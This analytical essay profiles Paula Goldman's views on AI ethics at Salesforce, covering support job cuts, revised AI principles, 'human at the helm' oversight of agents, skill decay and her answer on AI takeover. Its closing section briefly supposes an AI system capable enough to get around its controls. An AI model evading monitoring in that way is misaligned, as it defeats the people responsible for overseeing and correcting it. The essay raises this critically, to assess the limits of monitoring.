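In July 2025 Benioff told Fortune (2025) that there would still be plenty of jobs for humans, though the jobs might change. The next month, he said in a podcast interview that he had reduced Salesforce's own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (quoted in Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). By then, AI agents were handling about as many customer conversations as people were, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. Support costs had fallen by 17% since around the start of the year,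 according to Burleigh (2025).

Salesforce disputes that it laid off 4,000 people. A spokesperson says in TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* that support cases had declined and the company no longer needed to refill vacant support engineer jobs. In December the company said it had moved roles from support into sales, according to HRKatha's *Salesforce clarifies workforce rebalancing amid debate on AI replacing jobs* (2025). Salesforce (2026) wrote in April that it had redeployed "hundreds" of support engineers and left other jobs unfilled.

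These accounts can all be true, but they don't explain what happened to everyone, since hundreds of people is far fewer than 4,000. A company can also move a role without moving the person in it, by closing a job in support, opening one in sales and hiring someone new. It seems clear that about 4,000 support jobs went, and that some of the people who had held them found other work at Salesforce.

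Goldman does not appear to have commented publicly on the support cuts. In her letter in the 2024 customer survey, she wrote that AI serves its highest purpose when it enhances human judgment, creativity and empathy instead of replacing them. The cuts are hard to reconcile with that view unless the lost jobs required very little judgment, creativity or empathy. That is unlikely, because Salesforce's own article praised the redeployed engineers for staying calm under pressure and solving problems with incomplete information.

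The cuts also expose a weakness in the idea of giving employees a seat at the table. Support staff who help improve an agent can make it more accurate and save customers a lot of frustration. But if the company then needs fewer of them, they have helped eliminate their own jobs, and colleagues elsewhere may decide to keep what they know to themselves. Employees would have more reason to cooperate if they also had a say in staffing, or if the company first promised them other work. In her public remarks, Goldman calls for a say in how AI shapes the work, but not for either of these measures.

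### When a safeguard costs sales

Most of the safeguards in Goldman's argument impose little burden. Leaving a box unticked adds one click for a marketer, and an audit trail also helps a company see where its AI budget goes.

Keeping people available to talk to customers costs more than leaving the calls to AI. Goldman told CXOTalk that a company could use AI to deflect all its calls, and that this might be great or might drive away customers who wanted a person. She advised looking at the value to customers as well as efficiency. Suppose a company would save $1 million a year by closing its phone line, and earns $500 a year from each customer. Closing the line loses money if it makes more than 2,000 customers leave. If 1,500 leave, the company still gains $250,000 a year, so it has a business case for closing the line even though many of the customers who stayed are worse off.

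The business case changes again when customers can't leave. A benefits office that replaces its phone staff with an AI agent won't lose claimants to a rival, however badly the agent treats them. The people who most need someone to talk to would then have the least commercial influence, so they would need protection beyond the business case, such as a legal right to speak to a person.

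## How her account of AI ethics changed after generative AI

Goldman now talks mostly about chatbots and agents. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, her main worry was AI that helps make decisions about people. In her 2021 podcast for MIT Sloan Management Review, she said that AI is only as good as the data it gets, and that the data comes from imperfect human decisions. Her examples were loans, jobs and criminal justice.

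Loan officers and recruiters have biases of their own, and a doctor looking at a cancer scan may be tired, so Goldman didn't conclude that people should make these decisions without AI. She hoped that combining AI with human judgment and guardrails would open up more opportunities. She still held that view in 2026, though by then she had a different kind of AI in mind.

Generative AI produces text, images or other content instead of scoring or classifying data. Goldman wrote for the MIT Sloan Management Review panel that the move to "content creation" brought new risks with higher stakes for a global business. A model that scores sales prospects can score one wrongly, whereas a chatbot can tell a customer about a refund policy that doesn't exist, in the same confident tone as a correct answer.

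In *How Five Years of Tech Ethics Will Inform the Era of AI*, Goldman (2023) divided her office's work into two periods. In the first, predictive AI spread during the pandemic and the movement for racial justice, and her team tried to stop personalised marketing from eroding privacy or worsening bias. After generative AI arrived, the team wrote new guidelines and an AI acceptable use policy, which restricts high-risk uses such as medical or legal advice.

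In Thriving on Overload's 2025 podcast interview, *Paula Goldman on trust patterns, intentional orchestration, enhancing human connection*, Goldman still said that AI needs more scrutiny when it helps decide who gets a job, a concern that predated generative AI.

ChatGPT also brought her a much bigger audience. Friends who used to ask polite questions over dinner started calling her, some of them anxious about becoming obsolete. According to Goldman's website, *Fast Company* magazine named her to its AI 20. In "All of a Sudden the Moment Is Here", published in *Canadian Business*, she compared the change to practising baseball for years and finally getting to pitch.

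### The changing principles

On CXOTalk in September 2026, Goldman said that accuracy "was always on our list" of AI principles and moved to the front because generative models give varying and sometimes false answers. Accuracy did come to the front, but it was not one of the original principles. Salesforce began writing those in 2018, before she joined, and in 2020 listed them as responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive.

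In February 2023, *Generative AI* (Goldman and Baxter, 2023) set out five further guidelines and gave accuracy its own heading. Co-author Kathy Baxter had worked on the original principles.

| | Original principles | 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | Responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering, inclusive | Accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment, sustainability |
| Accuracy | No heading | First heading |
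| Bias | Under "responsible" and "inclusive" | Under "safety" |
| Openness | Explain why AI made a prediction | Say when AI created the content |
| Environment | No heading | Under "sustainability" |

Accuracy mattered to Salesforce before 2023. On a page with a later version of the original principles, Salesforce commits to "scientific standards", and Goldman was already talking about facial recognition errors in 2021. She made a small mistake in recalling the list.

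Inclusion and accountability also lost their own headings, which is a larger change. Salesforce presented the 2023 guidelines as an addition to the original principles, so it hasn't formally dropped any of them. But when it reported on its AI agents in 2025, it displayed the five newer headings.

The guidelines in Salesforce's *Generative AI* include several ways to deal with false output. A product can cite its sources, highlight statistics and dates for the user to check, or require human review before AI-written code goes live. Another method is to limit a model to correct and current documents, which Goldman called "dynamic grounding" when she spoke to Canadian Business. This method depends on the quality of the documents, because a model that follows an outdated policy will still give the wrong answer.

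On CXOTalk, Goldman said the guardrails keep evolving but "the principles stay constant over time". That is true of transparency and empowerment, which appear in both lists under slightly different names. Goldman also repeated one of the company's favourite questions, almost unchanged, in 2026. Baxter had said in 2020 that everyone should ask "should we do this?" as well as "can we do this?"

Different people now have to answer the question, though. Baxter was talking about what Salesforce builds and deploys, while Goldman was mainly advising customers on which tasks to give to AI. General-purpose models make Goldman's version of the question more pressing, since a supplier can't foresee every task. They also leave more of the decision to the customer.

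Her vocabulary has changed too. In 2025 she told Thriving on Overload that she doesn't love the word "ethics" for her team's work and much prefers "trust". She thinks calling it "trust" makes the work a source of innovation and gets the whole company involved. She also called Salesforce's trust features "one of our differentiators as we go to market".

"Trust" is easier to sell than "ethics", but it covers less. A customer may trust software because it works as promised, while other people may still object to how the customer uses it. The employees who protested against the ICE pitch objected to how the product would be used, not to its reliability.

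### From human in the loop to human at the helm

Goldman traces the phrase "human in the loop" to the Cold War, when military technology could detect incoming missiles and people had to decide which decisions to leave to it. In business, it came to mean that a person reviews each AI output or decision before it takes effect. For example, someone who edits an AI-written email before sending it is in the loop.

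An agent can take thousands of steps towards a goal, and Goldman told CXOTalk that it isn't practical for a person to verify 50,000 data points. At ten seconds each, that would take about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks, so the company might as well do the job without the agent.

Salesforce's alternative is a "human at the helm", a person who sets an agent's goal and limits, handles exceptions and remains accountable. Goldman named it a priority for 2024 in her December 2023 article. In Salesforce's *Trusted AI Needs a Human at the Helm* (March 2024), she wrote that people "aren't always rowing the boat" but steering the ship.

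She used the slogan "a copilot, not an autopilot" in the same article, so it was not an earlier stage of her thinking. In April she told a London audience that having a person sign off on consequential decisions was "no longer enough". Hinchliffe and Abrams describe her alternative as a human copilot who takes part throughout, whereas the copilot in March was the AI.

By 2025 she was explaining the phrase as a response to agents that carry out whole tasks. But in March 2024 she had written that AI assistants would become agents "someday". She seems to have chosen the phrase for assistants that produced too much for people to review, and it later suited agents even better.

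Her best example is 1-800Accountant, a Salesforce customer that provides financial services to small businesses. Every tax season it gets a surge of questions. AI answers routine ones, such as whether a return has been filed, and people handle questions about tax strategy. Goldman says the company divides the work this way because personal financial advice is regulated and because a conversation about strategy is a good chance to build a relationship.

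Her general instructions for setting up an agent would work roughly like this at such a firm. Some of the details are invented.

1. **Set the goal.** The agent answers customers' questions about the progress of their tax returns.
2. **Exclude topics.** The firm switches off subjects such as investments.
3. **Define when to escalate.** If a customer asks how to pay less tax next year, the agent passes the conversation to an accountant. In other situations it might stop work or alert someone.
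4. **Record actions.** An audit trail keeps what the agent did and what people did, so that staff can tell them apart.
5. **Review anomalies.** Staff decide in advance what to look for, such as a sudden rise in repeat questions, and adjust the agent when they find a problem.

Goldman also distinguishes between letting an agent read information and letting it act. A CXOTalk viewer suggested an agent that looks for inefficiencies across a company's departments. She liked the idea but would keep the agent away from financial transactions and employees' medical records. If it found two teams doing the same work, she thought a manager should decide what to do.

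The third step is harder than it looks, because the agent has to identify which questions to pass on. For some customers, answering "Should I file for an extension?" means giving financial advice, and if the agent treats the question as routine, no accountant sees it.

The fifth step has a similar weakness. Salesforce has a "command center" that summarises millions of interactions and picks out anomalies, but an error that affects everyone may not look like an anomaly. If the agent gives every customer the wrong filing deadline, no answer will stand out from the rest.

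Goldman says the arrangement at 1-800Accountant gave the firm's experts more capacity and cut call volume by "significant percentages", but gives no figures. The useful measure would be how often the agent answered questions it should have passed to an expert.

Companies can also give AI the wrong task. Goldman met an executive from a British town council that had tried AI note-taking for its social workers. The tool would have saved them hours of typing at the office after visits, but the social workers rejected it. They wanted to go back to the office and talk to their colleagues, partly so that they didn't have to burden their spouses with what they had seen. The council put the experiment on hold. An audit trail would not have shown this problem, because the software could have worked as planned.

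### Fixed rules and varying answers

Ordinary software is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same result. Generative models are probabilistic, and Goldman told CXOTalk that someone who asks a model the same question ten times might get ten different answers. That variation works well for creative writing, but a multinational company needs consistency when an answer has legal implications.

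She doesn't want to remove the variation, because the same flexibility lets a model understand customers who word the same question differently. Older chatbots often failed at this and left people stuck in a loop. She proposes combining a flexible model with fixed rules. For example, a marketing team can let a model write the copy while restricting it to approved product information, brand colours and image proportions.

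How reliable such a rule is depends on where it is enforced. If a company doesn't want an agent to give refunds above $100, it can have the payment system block them, and the limit will hold whatever the model produces. If the company only writes the limit into the model's instructions, the model may not follow it. Some of Goldman's examples can't be fully reduced to fixed rules. Software can check a colour code exactly, but judging whether a sentence has the right brand tone usually requires a person or another probabilistic model.

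A CXOTalk viewer asked whether these controls sit inside or outside the language model. Goldman did not say which, but said they bring determinism into the system by "setting the box". A company buying an agent would want to know where the controls sit, at least for any rule that protects money or private data.

### *Manage the Machine*

Goldman's book is a guide to dividing work between people and AI. It covers business functions including sales, customer service, hiring, product design and law. She argues that anyone who uses AI agents is now a manager and needs to learn how to delegate to them. She told CXOTalk that she wrote the book to counter the idea that AI is a "godlike force" that only a couple of hundred researchers could understand.

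The comparison with management makes AI less mysterious, and it puts responsibility on the person who assigns the work. But an employee usually changes little from week to week, while a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The agent's record may then be a poor guide to what it will do, and a manager would need to repeat the tests after every change.

Several of Goldman's examples are about creative work. A lip balm company used AI to go through a large amount of customer feedback and learned that people might care more about scent than texture. The company's AI also suggested that people who love their cats might love cat litter.

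For tasks like these, Goldman recommends "human goes first", the practice designers used to create IKEA's ten-pound couch. She says the designers called it "front-loading the brief" and that the couch ended up in a museum exhibit.

The story supports the modest claim that a vague request tends to produce a conventional answer. It doesn't show that going first works better in general, because nobody knows what the designers would have made without AI, or with AI and a better prompt. Being exhibited in a museum is also a different kind of success from selling couches.

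Most of the published praise for the book comes from endorsements, and independent reviews are hard to find. Benioff, Goldman's own chief executive, called it "an essential guide". Her publisher also quotes Marissa Mayer, who runs an AI company, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who described the book as "deeply reported and grounded in real case studies".

### Who is in charge when AI supplies the information

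A CXOTalk viewer, Swami Vaidyanathan, asked Goldman who is really setting the strategy if AI shapes the information that reaches a leader and gathers it faster than the leader can process it.

Goldman replied that smart companies choose the data their AI uses, such as decades of their own records, instead of relying on a generic model. She said they also supervise the results and hold people accountable for them. When Michael Krigsman, the host, asked again who was at the helm, she said, "we are. We have to be."

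Her reply is more convincing about what should happen than about what does. A leader who chooses the records still can't tell what the AI left out of its summary without reading a good part of them. Holding leaders accountable gives them a reason to do that reading, but they may still not have time for it.

One of Goldman's own stories suggests a better answer. Nike used AI to help design a shoe for a marathon runner, who noticed holes in the back. He knew from experience that they would collect dirt, and he suggested a fix. He could overrule the AI because he knew something about running that he hadn't learned from it.

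People who rely on AI for too long may lose that kind of independent knowledge. Goldman told CXOTalk that she thinks this "skill decay" is real. It is one reason she favours pauses that make people think for themselves.

Research gives her grounds for concern. Scientific American reports evidence that relying on AI tools has begun to erode the skills of doctors and software engineers. In a survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills this way. According to Work Shift, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 319 knowledge workers about nearly 1,000 tasks and found that those who trusted AI more did less critical thinking. This second survey can't show that trust caused the difference, since people may trust AI most with easy tasks that need little thought.

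HR Dive describes an article in which researchers from American, British and Swiss universities warn that managers who leave tasks like generating ideas to AI may develop less moral insight and less knowledge of their work. The danger is greatest for managers under intense time pressure, who are also the most likely to skip a pause.

Salesforce has taken both sides on whether AI strengthens or weakens people's abilities. Its paper *A New Definition of Smart* argues that AI enhances human thinking when companies integrate it properly. A summary of one of Goldman's articles for Salesforce raises the possibility that agents are weakening "the skills we already have", and mentions that company researchers are studying this. Both could be right about different workplaces, but a customer who read only *A New Definition of Smart* would have little reason to plan for skill decay.

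Keeping a human at the helm could make the problem worse. If AI takes the routine questions and people get only the difficult ones, new accountants lose the work they would have learned from. Communications of the ACM warns that deskilling can reduce people's ability to diagnose critical problems, which is what an accountant has to do when an agent escalates a case. Krigsman mentioned the talent pipeline when he asked Goldman for advice to chief executives, but she talked about reporting lines and giving employees a say.

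Companies could apply her "human goes first" practice to supervision by having accountants answer a random sample of routine questions before looking at the agent's answers. The accountants would stay in practice and, if they knew the right answers, catch mistakes that don't look like anomalies. If the agent gets one answer in 100 wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error.

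### Her reply on AI takeover

Krigsman also asked whether the idea of AI taking over ever scares her. She didn't say yes or no, but said she approaches the subject with humility because no one knows exactly how fast the technology will progress or which capabilities will come next. She proposed better controls, including security limits, adversarial testing and AI that people can monitor, which she called "a great concern to me". She thought buyers should demand these controls from suppliers, and that getting them right would put people "in a much better position" to handle emerging risks.

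Her tone was a little different in her December 2023 article, where she distanced herself from both the "hype" and the "hysteria" around AI. By 2026 she was putting more weight on how much is unknown, but she still treats the risk mainly as a matter of building and buying products carefully.

That approach suits an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions about tax returns. It is less reassuring for a system capable enough to get around its controls, which is what many people mean by a takeover. Monitoring would matter even more with such a system, and Goldman did not say in her reply whether a company should give up a profitable system it could not monitor.
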